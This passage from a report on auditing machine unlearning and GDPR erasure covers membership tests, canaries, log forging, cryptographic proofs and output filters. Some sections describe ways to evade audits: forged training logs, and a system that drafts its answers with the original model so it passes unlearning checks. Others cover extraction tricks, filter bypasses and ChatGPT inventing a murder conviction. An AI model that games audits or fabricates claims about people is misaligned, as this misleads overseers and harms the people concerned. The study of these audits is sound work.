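A third option is to compare the published text with an unpublished draft. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan sites about him. Similarly, Hanneke's post might score high because the model learned from other people's replies to it.

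A tester can't learn the false alarm rate for Hanneke's post from comparison posts, even perfectly matched ones. That rate is the share of models trained without her post that would still score it highly, but the comparison posts show only how one model scores other posts. Suppose half of all models trained without her post would score it highly, and no model would score the comparison posts highly. The test would appear never to give false alarms, though its false alarm rate for her post would be 50%.

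There are some good replies, but none fully answers the objection. One is to control the error rate across a whole list of accusations instead of for each person. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) does this for language models, and *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) demonstrates a related method on image classifiers. An authority could then report that it had identified 200 posts and expected no more than ten to be errors. It would not know which ones were errors, so the result would support a finding about the developer's general practice more than one about Hanneke. The method also still needs unseen texts that resemble the tested ones.

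The developer is better placed than an outsider to supply those texts because it knows what it trained on. It could hold back a random sample of forum posts from training for later audits. The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who ask for erasure probably don't write typical posts.

The legal setting also weakens the objection. Zhang and colleagues had in mind a writer suing a developer that denies using a text. In an erasure case, the training files may already show that the developer used the person's data, and the developer bears the burden of proof, so an authority can ask it to explain a high score.

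### Planting random text

A tester who plants the text in the training data can calculate the false positive rate exactly. Security researchers call this text a canary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After the developer trains its model, the tester scores the real number and all the alternatives, or a large sample of them, and checks where the real one ranks.

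If the model has never seen the number, every rank is equally likely, so the chance that the real number lands among the top k of N possibilities is at most k/N. With a billion possible numbers, the chance of landing in the top ten million is at most 1%, whatever the model and however the developer trained it. The tester doesn't have to retrain anything, but must publish the text before the developer collects it and get scores from the model afterwards.

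This works only if the planted text doesn't influence anything else on the web. A random string hidden in a page's code should be safe, since only software is likely to read it, but a memorable fake fact would not be.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. The first is a watermark, which a publisher adds by slightly favouring certain words in its text according to a secret key. The publisher then looks for the same preference in the model's output. In one set of experiments, the preference was detectable with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked. The second is word-for-word extraction of a long passage that can't be guessed from the prompt.

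Canaries are limited as a test of erasure because they only show what happened to the canaries. A dishonest developer that recognised them could remove them and leave the real data in place, and even an honest method may affect canaries and real data differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TAPE*, removed images carrying a planted mark from a model that recognised handwritten digits. Afterwards, the model no longer responded to the mark, but it still identified about 80% of the genuine images it was supposed to forget. It also identified about 80% of images it had never seen, so the result doesn't prove that the genuine images had left a trace. But it does show that the disappearance of a planted mark is little evidence that other data has been erased.

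### Rerunning the training

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also use random choice, but to test an unlearning method rather than one finished model. Their auditor divides the data that the method might have to forget into batches and picks half of the batches at random. The auditor trains a model on those batches and the data to keep, then uses the method to remove the picked batches. The auditor then guesses which batches were picked, looking only at the final model. If unlearning works perfectly, the guesses are right half the time on average.

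The audit converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε, the number that limits how far an unlearned model may differ from one made without the data. The simplest version has two batches, one of which the auditor selects by tossing a coin. Each possible unlearned model may differ by ε from the model without either batch, so the two may differ from each other by up to 2ε. The auditor can then be right at most e^(2ε)/(1 + e^(2ε)) of the time:

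- at ε = 0.1, at most 55%;
- at ε = 1, at most 88%.

If the auditor is right 95% of the time over a long series of runs, ε must be at least 1.47. A developer that had promised ε = 1 would have either broken its promise or relied on a wrong proof. With more batches there are more possible selections, so a good score can show that ε is much higher. The auditor doesn't have to guess about every batch. The final calculation allows for luck, but still has a 5% chance of overstating the lower bound on ε.

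Before guessing, the auditor does practice runs in which the selection is known. These runs show what score each item tends to get after the method has removed it and when it was never in the training data, as in a likelihood-ratio test.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested methods that have no valid proof for the models involved. One model classified small photos from the CIFAR-100 collection and had to forget 4,500 of its training images. The researchers chose these images either at random or mostly from different categories than the images it kept. The other model predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays and had to forget the lines of 33 of the 300 roles.

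| Unlearning method | Photos, random selection | Photos, separate categories | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the data's effect and subtracting it | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Running training backwards on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Training further on the remaining data only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |

*Lower bounds on ε found by Sarmasarkar and colleagues.*

An ε of 3 already allows a good test to find traces nearly every time, so most of these methods fail badly. But all the bounds above 50 come from the photo model. For the Shakespeare model, the bounds ranged from 0.17 to about 16, including the bounds for a fourth method that alternates forward and backward training. Running training backwards left obvious traces of the photos but almost no detectable trace of the plays. An authority shouldn't assume that a method that passed on one model will pass on another.

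The method with the bound of 142.5 has a proof, but only for models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, and the photo model's loss isn't convex. If a developer had called the method certified for this model, the audit would have caught the mistake.

The audit gave very small bounds for two methods whose proofs covered the way they were used. For the noise-based method by Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was about zero, even when the guarantee was relaxed to ε = 100,000, which is effectively no guarantee. Either the method removes far more than it guarantees or the auditor is missing something, a doubt that Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise. They also tried the audit on simpler, convex problems, where they expected it to be more accurate. In one case with a guarantee of ε = 5, their best test could establish only about 1.5.

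The audit's setup also makes the contrast look larger than it is. The audit used 4,500 batches of one photo each for the unproven methods and six batches of 750 photos for the proven ones, because larger batches give the auditor a better chance of noticing a faint trace. Six batches allow only 20 selections. Under the paper's formula, perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2, so the proven methods could not have scored 50. The bound near zero still means that the auditor did little better than chance.

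This audit is hard to use on a commercial model mainly because **the auditor must be able to rerun training**, and must also know the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Each unproven method took 50 practice runs and ten test runs. For a language model that takes 184,000 chip-hours to train, which is fairly small by current standards, 60 runs would take about 11 million chip-hours.

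An authority might instead have the developer audit a small version of its model, but the difference between the photo and Shakespeare results is a reason not to rely too heavily on that. The audit also doesn't show whether the developer ever applied the method to Hanneke's post.

### Comparing the model before and after

A less demanding approach is to compare the model before and after the removal. In the TAPE method by Wang and colleagues, the person who requested the deletion asks both models the same questions and subtracts one set of answers from the other. Software then tries to reconstruct the deleted items from the difference. A closer reconstruction is supposed to mean that the developer removed more information.

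When 20 photos were deleted from a collection of small images, the reconstructions scored 0.973 out of 1 for similarity, and the check correctly recognised the removal 97.4% of the time. On a second collection, the similarity was only 0.174, and the check was right 84.4% of the time. The check became less reliable as more items were deleted. All the tests used small image models.

Wang and colleagues' method measures how much of the data's influence was removed, but an auditor mainly wants to know how much remains. If the developer reduced the strength of a post's trace from ten to four, comparing the old and new models would reveal a large drop. It would not reveal the remaining four unless the auditor also knew how a model trained without the post behaves. The comparison also requires the old model, so the developer has to keep a copy that still contains the data it was told to erase.

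Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, apply the idea to language models. For each text, they calculate a gap, which is how far the average log-probability of its tokens has fallen between the old model and the new one. If the removal worked, the gap should be large for texts in the forget set and almost zero for the rest. Three of the 11 unlearning methods they tried often failed to separate the two groups clearly, so they added another round of training that pushes the gap for the forget set up to 6. A gap of 6 means that each token is about 400 times less likely on average.

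This round of training improves the number that the auditor will read, but it doesn't establish that the new model resembles one retrained without the data. A retrained model might give Hanneke's post a much higher probability than the new model does, simply because the post is ordinary Dutch.

A bigger problem for an auditor is that the finished system drafts each answer with the original model, from which nothing has been removed, and uses the new model only to reject drafts. Tiwary and colleagues report that the system matches a retrained model on the before-and-after comparison. An auditor who accepted that result would be approving a service that still runs on the old parameters. The auditor should find out which model writes the answers, and shouldn't let the developer choose and run the only test.

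### What a pass and a fail are worth

Suppose an authority thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has left a trace of Hanneke's post. It uses a test with a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 26%, like the first threshold in the made-up example. If the model fails, the chance of a trace rises to 84%. If it passes, the chance falls only to 44%, so a pass is very weak evidence that the post has been erased.

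One test can find a trace of the data but can't rule out traces that other tests might find. A pass is informative only if the test would probably have detected a trace. If the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a trace that is present, is 95%, a model with a trace will still pass 5% of the time. An auditor who wants to rely on a pass therefore has to measure the power, for example by running the same test on models in which the developer has deliberately left part of the data's influence. Content that a model no longer produces can also return after later changes to the model, so a pass applies only to the version tested.

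A failed test also needs interpretation. If a model completes Hanneke's post word for word, the text is clearly still available, but it may come from a copy that the developer never found. An authority could reasonably order the developer to look for that copy without concluding that the developer had ignored the request. A failure in Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit shows that the method doesn't achieve a given ε, but it doesn't identify whose data the method left behind. A high membership score is the weakest evidence of failure, unless the tester can defend the false positive rate.

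A score can also be suspiciously low. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found that unlearning leaves detectable "fingerprints" in a language model's behaviour and internal calculations. A fingerprint gives the auditor evidence that the developer did something, but other people can look for it too.

### What testing can reveal about people

Someone who can query a model before and after an erasure may be able to work out whose data the developer removed. If the old model completed Hanneke's post and the new one gives the post's wording an unusually low probability, she probably asked for erasure. People who wanted links delisted also risked revealing that they had asked.

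An audit can also put at risk the privacy of people who never asked for their data to be deleted. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) consider an auditor who follows the rules but is curious, and a developer who may carry out only part of an unlearning update. The auditor already knows which records the developer was supposed to delete. The paper proves that the audit can leak information about the records that remain.

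Their theorem links the audit's errors to what the auditor can learn:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

Here α is the chance that the audit passes a developer who did only part of the work, and α′ is the chance that it fails an honest one. The number β measures how much better than guessing the auditor can tell whether a particular retained record was in the training data. The number κ depends largely on how similarly that record and the deleted ones affect the model. The full theorem also subtracts some terms that become negligible for a large training set and a fixed number of questions.

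If another customer, Joost, also wrote on the shop's forum about rowing with a slipped disc, training on his post would shift the model's parameters in much the same direction as training on Hanneke's. His post would therefore also affect the model's answers to the questions that best reveal whether hers still affects the model. The auditor could avoid this by choosing questions unrelated to Joost's post, but only if they knew about it.

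In Tang and colleagues' experiments, when the deleted records made up no more than a tenth of the data, κ was at least 0.2 for the most exposed retained record. If the audit makes each kind of error 5% of the time, β is then at least 0.18, and the auditor could tell whether that record was in the training data 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The actual leaks were larger than the theorem's minimum. For most retained records, though, κ was close to zero, and it shrank as the number of deleted records grew.

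The proof covers only convex models and audits done by asking the model questions. The auditor sees the model's probabilities with some random noise but never its parameters, and doesn't tailor the questions to the person whose record might leak. Tang and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on shopping records and small photos. Asking more questions again made the audit more accurate and exposed more about the retained data, though the proof doesn't extend to these models. Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve the trade-off, because the auditor can cancel it out by asking more questions.

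*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that querying both the old model and the new one can reveal more about the retained records than querying either alone. Gu and colleagues found that some approximate unlearning methods increase the risk of exposing retained records even before an audit.

Retraining from scratch doesn't always prevent this. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks for which someone who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions and observing the results, even though the system retrains perfectly each time.

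These leaks matter more when the auditor is a private firm that the developer allowed to test the model so that the firm would not see the training files. An authority that can already inspect those files could look up Joost's post anyway.

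## Can records of training and deletion prove what tests cannot?

Statistical tests can only estimate whether Hanneke Vos's post left a trace in a model. An auditor can also ask which texts the developer used at each training step and whether it retrained the model after she requested erasure. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the procedure the developer followed is the only part of unlearning that anyone can audit.

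### The same model from different data

Different training data can produce the same model. Suppose a shop trains a model with a single parameter, which is set to the average of its customers' records. The three records are 3, 5 and 7, so the parameter is 5. If the shop deletes Hanneke's record, the 5, and retrains on 3 and 7, the parameter is 5 again. The shop has unlearned her record perfectly, yet the model is the same as before. A shop whose only records are 1 and 9 would also get this model.

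An auditor who sees only the finished model can't tell which records produced it, or whether the developer retrained it at all. The auditor might ask for a training log, which lists the batch of records used at each step and the model's parameters before and after. The auditor can then repeat a step and compare the resulting parameters with those in the log, allowing for small rounding differences.

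But a training step usually depends only on the average effect of its batch. Say the parameter is 4, and each step moves it a tenth of the way towards the batch average. A batch of 3, 5 and 7 moves it to 4.1, and so does a batch of 4 and 6. A dishonest developer could log the second batch in place of the first, keep the old model, and claim it had never used Hanneke's record.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the developer collects data, a suitable substitute almost certainly exists if the batches are large enough. In a small experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, they replaced batches of 1,000 images and came within about 0.000001 of the original parameters.

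They conclude that a developer can credibly claim only to have followed a particular procedure, which must be open to outside scrutiny. The same is true of certified unlearning, because a theorem about a method applies to a model only if the developer used that method on it.

### How hard is it to fake a step?

The example with the average is easy to fake because it has only one parameter. Suppose the model also learns the records' spread, measured by their average squared distance from the mean. For 3, 5 and 7 this is about 2.7, but for 3 and 7 it is 4, so removing Hanneke's record now changes the model. In a language model, a substitute batch would have to match the original's effect on billions of parameters at once.

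*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) sets out conditions that an auditor can check on a saved model. If they hold, no other batch could have produced exactly the same training step. They held for every saved model in the experiments, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The results conflict because Thudi and colleagues accept a near match, while the later work requires an exact one. The 2023 paper also found that small mismatches grow during training until the final models are noticeably different. Teodora Baluta, presenting the work, suggested that courts could use such a test to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

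Requiring an exact match can be unfair to honest developers, though. A computer that keeps only three digits, for example, can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it gets 100, because it rounds 100.4 down both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds up to 101. Graphics chips add numbers in different orders, so two runs of the same training step can differ slightly even when the developer is honest.

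Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these rounding differences and the errors left by forging. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than the differences from rounding. With bfloat16, a less precise number format that speeds up training, they were still about 100 times larger. An auditor who knew how much rounding to expect would have caught these forgeries.

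Hanneke's case is less reassuring. A forger hiding one post needs to replace only one item in a batch, and the rest of the batch dilutes most of the difference. When Suliman and colleagues replaced one item in a batch of 100 using bfloat16, the error was sometimes no larger than rounding error. But it varied a lot from step to step. This helps the auditor if the model trained on the item many times, because the forger has to succeed every time. Developers often train language models with a single pass through the data, however, so her post might appear in only one step. The largest model tested had 5.7 million parameters, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to a model with billions.

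The auditor also has to set the right tolerance. For one small network, Suliman and colleagues found differences of about 10⁻⁸ when they reran training on the same chip and up to 10⁻⁶ on another model of chip. An auditor who based the tolerance only on same-chip reruns would reject a genuine log from a developer with different hardware.

*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves, under some assumptions, that records able to imitate a given training step are extremely rare. They occupy a share of the space of possible records that is at most proportional to t^((d−r)/2), where t is the tolerance, d is how many numbers describe a record, and r depends on the model and its data. If d is 10 and r is 2, a tolerance ten times tighter makes this limit 10,000 times smaller. A forger would have to use very unusual records, which an auditor could look for.

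That argument doesn't cover copies. If another website republished Hanneke's post, the copy would imitate it perfectly and look completely normal.

The replies weaken the case against training logs, but not the case against relying on the finished model. A detailed log is harder to fake than Thudi and colleagues' first experiment suggested, and they had warned that stricter checks might catch their forgeries. The parameters alone still don't show which data produced them. Dishonesty is also a practical concern. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can get past some verification schemes while retaining information it claims to have removed.

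### Inventories and training logs

The simplest record is an inventory of the training data. The entry for Hanneke's post would give its web address, the date the developer copied it, and the filters the text passed through. It would also list every training set that included the post and every model trained on those sets. This history is called lineage, and an auditor needs it to work out which models an erasure request affects.

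An inventory costs little compared with training and works for a model of any size, but it proves only what the developer wrote down. If the developer gives the authority a hash of the inventory before training starts, the authority can detect later changes to it, but not texts the developer left out from the beginning. The auditor should also search the texts themselves, because a copy of Hanneke's post may be listed under another address.

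A training log also records how the developer used the data. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows how a developer could use such a log to erase data from a model. The log records which texts were in each small batch, along with the random seed and learning rate, and the developer saves the model at intervals. To erase a text, the developer repeats the training without it, starting from the last saved model that had not yet used it, as with the slices that Bourtoule and colleagues proposed.

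In the largest test, Abdullah X removed a random 5% of the data used for additional training of an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting parameters matched those from a separate run without that data, bit for bit. The test did not cover removing data from the model's original training.

The log takes up far less space than the saved models. Each batch adds a 32-byte entry and a list of its texts, so the entries for a million batches take up 32 megabytes, excluding the lists. One copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and the developer must also save the internal state of the training software.

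Repeating the training can be even more expensive. If Hanneke's post and 12 copies are scattered at random through the data, the first will appear about a fourteenth of the way through on average, so the developer has to repeat about 93% of the training. Abdullah X acknowledges that scattered requests can force an almost complete rerun.

The method also works only if the developer set it up before training and still has the same software and type of chip. An auditor has to trust that the log describes the model in use, or repeat some of the work to check.

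### Repeating part of the training

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes several checks on a training log, including rerunning suspicious segments. Rerunning takes so much compute that the auditor can do it for only a small share of them.

As with a sample of deletion requests, rerunning 60 random segments would probably expose a developer that had faked one in 20. But if the developer had faked only one of 10,000 segments, the one containing Hanneke's post, the same audit would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. An auditor checking a single erasure needs a way to find the right segment, such as an earlier log that lists where the post was used.

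A project by the company Gensyn removes the problem of tolerance by using software that does every calculation in a fixed order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used this software to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun any step on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the same result, whatever chip they use. Gensyn published the training data and saved the model every 100 steps. Rerunning everything on one machine isn't feasible, so the company wants many volunteers to check different steps.

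The fixed order slows training. *Verde* (2025), which uses the same software library, reports about 60% overhead for a Llama model with around a billion parameters. In its scheme, two or more parties carry out the same training and compare their results. If they disagree, they narrow the dispute to a single operation, which a referee can check with little computation. Running the training at least twice is a lot of computation for one erasure, and the scheme needs at least one party to be honest.

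Rerunning also requires access to the data. Gensyn published its training set, but publishing scraped forum posts would create a new privacy problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using a data centre that both sides trust, and finds that partial reruns there could verify practically every property of a training run. It also proposes that individual chips occasionally record what is in their memory, which would make it harder for a developer to hand over the log of a different run. It estimated that this was one to five years away.

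### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the model. The developer first publishes hashes of both, which prevents it from swapping them later. It then produces a proof that anyone can check with software.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents such a system for erasure. The developer proves that it trained the model on a particular set of records. After a deletion request, it proves that it applied the agreed unlearning method and that the person's record is no longer in the set. It must supply a new proof with every later update, so it can't quietly put the same record back.

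The guarantee applies to a record with a particular identifier, so a developer could add the same text again under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem unsolved because another person may have honestly supplied identical data. A valid proof could therefore cover Hanneke's original post while a copy from another website stayed in the training set.

The models were also tiny. Proving that a simple linear model had been retrained without ten of its 100 records took almost five minutes. The largest neural network had one hidden layer of four neurons, and proving its training took 24 minutes.

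Proving that the developer ran training backwards on the deleted records took only 53 seconds for the linear model. But this kind of proof doesn't show that the method worked. Sarmasarkar and colleagues found strong traces of deleted photos at the point where a developer would have finished this same procedure. An authority that accepted the proof without testing the method would be certifying a deletion that had failed.

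Later systems handle larger models by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days on one machine. Checking the combined proof takes a fraction of a second. This might suit the shop if it had fine-tuned its chatbot on customers' messages, but it would prove nothing about the developer's original training. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is designed to stop developers from substituting other data that has nearly the same effect.

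Proving the whole training of a large language model is still far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

Liang and colleagues instead prove how the finished model scores on texts that the auditor chooses. The developer has to commit to the model first, so it can't adjust the model to suit the test. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check.

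An auditor could use this to get a trustworthy score for Hanneke's post without seeing the parameters. The method can also compare two committed models, which could help with the before-and-after comparison by Tiwary and colleagues. They define auditability by a statistic that the provider calculates itself, and a proof would show that the calculation was correct. But the auditor would still have to interpret the score, which can lead to false alarms and misses like any other statistical test. The auditor must also check that the chatbot runs the model the developer committed to.

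### Secure hardware

Some processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter while a program is running. The processor can sign a statement identifying the software it loaded, a process called attestation. An auditor could approve a retraining program, then check the signature to confirm that the developer started that program.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs (2026)* describes how Nvidia has extended this protection to graphics chips, so that while a program runs, the data and the model's parameters stay protected in the chips' memory and on the connections between chips.

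Many existing systems have protection only on the main processor, which is too slow to train a large model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a method for private training in which the protected processor keeps the model and makes the updates, while an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy calculations. The protected processor then repeats a random sample of those calculations to check for cheating.

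Attestation avoids the need to prove every calculation cryptographically, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. It also doesn't establish that the program received the right data. If the developer's search missed a copy of Hanneke's post, the approved program will train on it and the signature will still be valid.

### How this compares with a deletion log

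A cryptographic proof, like an entry in a shop's deletion log, shows only that somebody carried out a procedure on one set of files. The proof is much harder to fake, but neither record reveals other copies, such as an old model on a backup server or the one the shop licensed.

An inspector can check a deletion log against the database, but a trained model can't be searched as reliably, so an auditor has to rely more on the records.

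Developers can't create most of these records afterwards. If a developer trained on Hanneke's post without logging the batches or saving earlier versions, it can't reconstruct exactly what happened. Because the developer has to demonstrate that it complied, the authority can still act on the missing evidence, as the Danish authority did with Danske Bank. But Hanneke would not learn from such a finding whether her post was still in the model.

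## Is blocking a model's outputs enough?

Hanneke Vos wants her forum post removed from the model, but the developer will probably offer her a cheaper remedy. It can delete the post from its training files, keep it out of future training, and install an output filter, which is software that stops a chatbot from showing certain content. None of these steps changes the model's parameters. How much they protect Hanneke depends on how many disclosures the filter misses and whether anyone can use the model without it.

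### The case for not retraining

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, Kota argues that deletion and exclusion are usually enough. Kota is a senior product manager at Microsoft, and the article appeared in June 2026 on the website of the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. When someone asks for erasure, Kota writes, privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and keep the person's data out of future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback loops. They don't retrain models that have already learned from the data because, Kota argues, one person's influence is spread so thinly over billions of parameters that retraining would do little for that person's privacy.

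Kota's position applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and an evaluation has already shown that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would reconsider retraining at the next planned refresh. Kota acknowledges that the position is untested in enforcement.

The condition about memorisation matters most, and a developer can easily meet it by using a bad test. Membership tests miss most traces in large language models, so a weak one will nearly always find nothing.

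Kota says developers can already guarantee and audit the exclusion of data from future training. That is probably right for a record in a customer database, but to exclude Hanneke's post, the developer would have to recognise the text every time it collects data from the web, including copies on other sites. Excluding the post also achieves less if the developer builds the next model from the old parameters or trains it on the old model's answers, because traces of the post could carry over.

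When the ICO consulted on people's rights in generative AI in 2024, developers and industry groups wanted companies to handle erasure in the product built around a model, mainly by filtering its outputs. The ICO had asked for practical evidence that filters work, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO looks at individuals’ rights in GenAI*. It received 28 responses, 11 from the creative industries and only three from the technology sector. One large developer thought that the companies using its models should have most of the responsibility, which would make an online shop, for example, answer for a model whose training data it has never seen.

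Civil society groups replied that developers who can't uphold people's rights are breaking the law and must retrain their models on data they are allowed to use. The groups also doubted that filters work, because users can get around them with carefully written prompts.

The ICO concluded that filters may not be enough because they "do not actually remove the data from the model". It told developers whose models contain personal data to have a way of fulfilling people's requests in the trained model itself. It had received no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights, and it warned that a developer's processing may be unlawful without effective tools for this. This is a problem for Kota's argument, which assumes that the training was lawful, because that may depend partly on whether the developer can respond properly to people like Hanneke.

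### What other authorities accept

Germany's data protection authorities took a similar position in their joint guidance, DSK's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024). They wrote that suppressing unwanted outputs is not generally erasure under Article 17, because the data behind an answer could remain available to the model in a form that relates to the person. They accepted that filters can help protect people. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the guidance names no case in which a filter would count as erasure. Whether parameters hold personal data is also disputed, and if Hamburg's authority was right that models hold none, a filtered model contains nothing the developer has to erase.

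France's CNIL gives developers more latitude. Under its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), they weigh the cost of retraining against the sensitivity of the data and the harm that disclosure could do, such as a false accusation of a crime. According to PPC Land, the CNIL expects robust filters where retraining would be disproportionate, and it prefers general rules against producing personal data over blacklists of names.

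The CNIL also lets developers handle many requests at once by retraining periodically. An earlier draft, CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), tied this retraining to the GDPR's deadlines for answering requests, which allow three months at most. That is very little time for a developer that retrains a large model once a year. Still, a filter that hides Hanneke's data until the developer trains the next model from scratch would be a reasonable compromise, because it would have to work only for a known period instead of forever.

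### How far the comparison with delisting goes

The BVDW, an association of more than 600 German digital companies, considers blocking outputs enough. In its *Konsultation zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), it told the federal authority that nobody can erase a person from a language model after training, because the model contains no editable records. It argued that blocking particular outputs protects people better and follows the logic of the CJEU's rulings on search engines.

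The comparison has some merit because delisting also leaves the source in place and only makes it harder to find, yet the CJEU considered it worth ordering.

But Google doesn't own the pages it delists. Someone who wants a page deleted can ask its publisher, who may have good journalistic reasons to refuse. An AI developer controls both the chatbot's answers and the parameters that produce them, and Hanneke has nobody else to ask.

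Delisting is also a much smaller task than blocking a chatbot's outputs. The search engine has to keep one known address out of the results for a person's name, and a checker can read those results. A chatbot has no fixed list of results to check. People can ask it what it knows about Hanneke Vos, which rower in Deventer has a bad back, or how a post beginning with her first sentence continues. They can ask in Turkish or request a short story about her. The answer might reveal her slipped disc without repeating any phrase from her post.

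A simple filter compares each answer with a list of names. It would stop "Hanneke Vos has a slipped disc", but it could miss "H. Vos", or the answer "yes, she does" to a question that names her. A more elaborate filter uses a second model to judge whether an answer discloses something private. This handles rewording better, but it still misses some disclosures and blocks some harmless answers. Suppose it blocks 99% of disclosures and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers, and that one answer in 10,000 discloses something. In a million answers, it would stop 99 of 100 disclosures and block about 10,000 harmless answers. Complaints about the blocked answers would give the developer a commercial reason to loosen the filter.

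Developers can also block a known method of attack. OpenAI stops users from asking ChatGPT to repeat text "forever", a trick that researchers used in 2023 to extract training data. The memorised text is still in the model, and another trick could extract it.

### Filters that block too much or too little

In April 2024 the Vienna campaign group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could block data on prompts such as his name, but only by blocking everything about him.

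A blacklist can easily block a name, but it is much harder to block one wrong fact in every possible wording. Schrems therefore had a choice between a chatbot that gave a false birthday for him and one that said nothing about him. The second option would also have deprived users of accurate information about a public figure.

A few months later, in November 2024, users encountered an example of that second option when they noticed that ChatGPT could not produce the name "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. When one of these names came up, ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media found that this happened even if a user asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left.

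Ars Technica traced the practice to the case of Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed wrongdoing by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements.

The block affected everyone who shared a listed name. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. The block also let strangers disrupt the service. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, put the name in barely legible letters in an image, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed it. A website could perhaps have kept ChatGPT from reading its pages in the same way.

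The filter also blocked too little. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT would have recorded a complete success, even though the filter would not have stopped another company's chatbot from repeating the bribery story.

The error messages also let the public compile a list of blocked people, with much less effort than it took to work out who had requested delisting. The reasons for the blocks were harder to guess. Scorza had posted that he filed an erasure request, according to ZME Science, but nobody confirmed that this caused the block. Turley had written about ChatGPT inventing a harassment scandal about him, but said that he never sued and that OpenAI never contacted him. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. The Independent reported that OpenAI had lifted that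 block but that the other five names were still blocked at the time. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the method neither sustainable nor scalable, which seems fair for a service with so many users who have the same name as someone else.

### A murder that never happened

noyb's second complaint raises a different difficulty. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year sentence. All of this was false, but his home town and the number and sex of his children were right. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Norway's authority in March 2025. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

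By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about a person, and its answers no longer included the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that hiding false information is not enough, because the GDPR applies to data a company uses internally as much as to data it shows people. The group adds that Holmen can't be sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

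Retraining might not help Holmen much, though. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinated statements are new content rather than copies of wrong training data. If no document ever accused Holmen of murder, the developer has nothing to leave out, and a retrained model could invent another crime. For an invented accusation, a reliable output filter may protect the person better than exact unlearning.

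Unlike such a filter, web search gives the model better material to work from, and the old answer could return if a user turned the search off or a company used the model without it. An auditor who saw only the improved answer could easily conclude that OpenAI had fixed the model.

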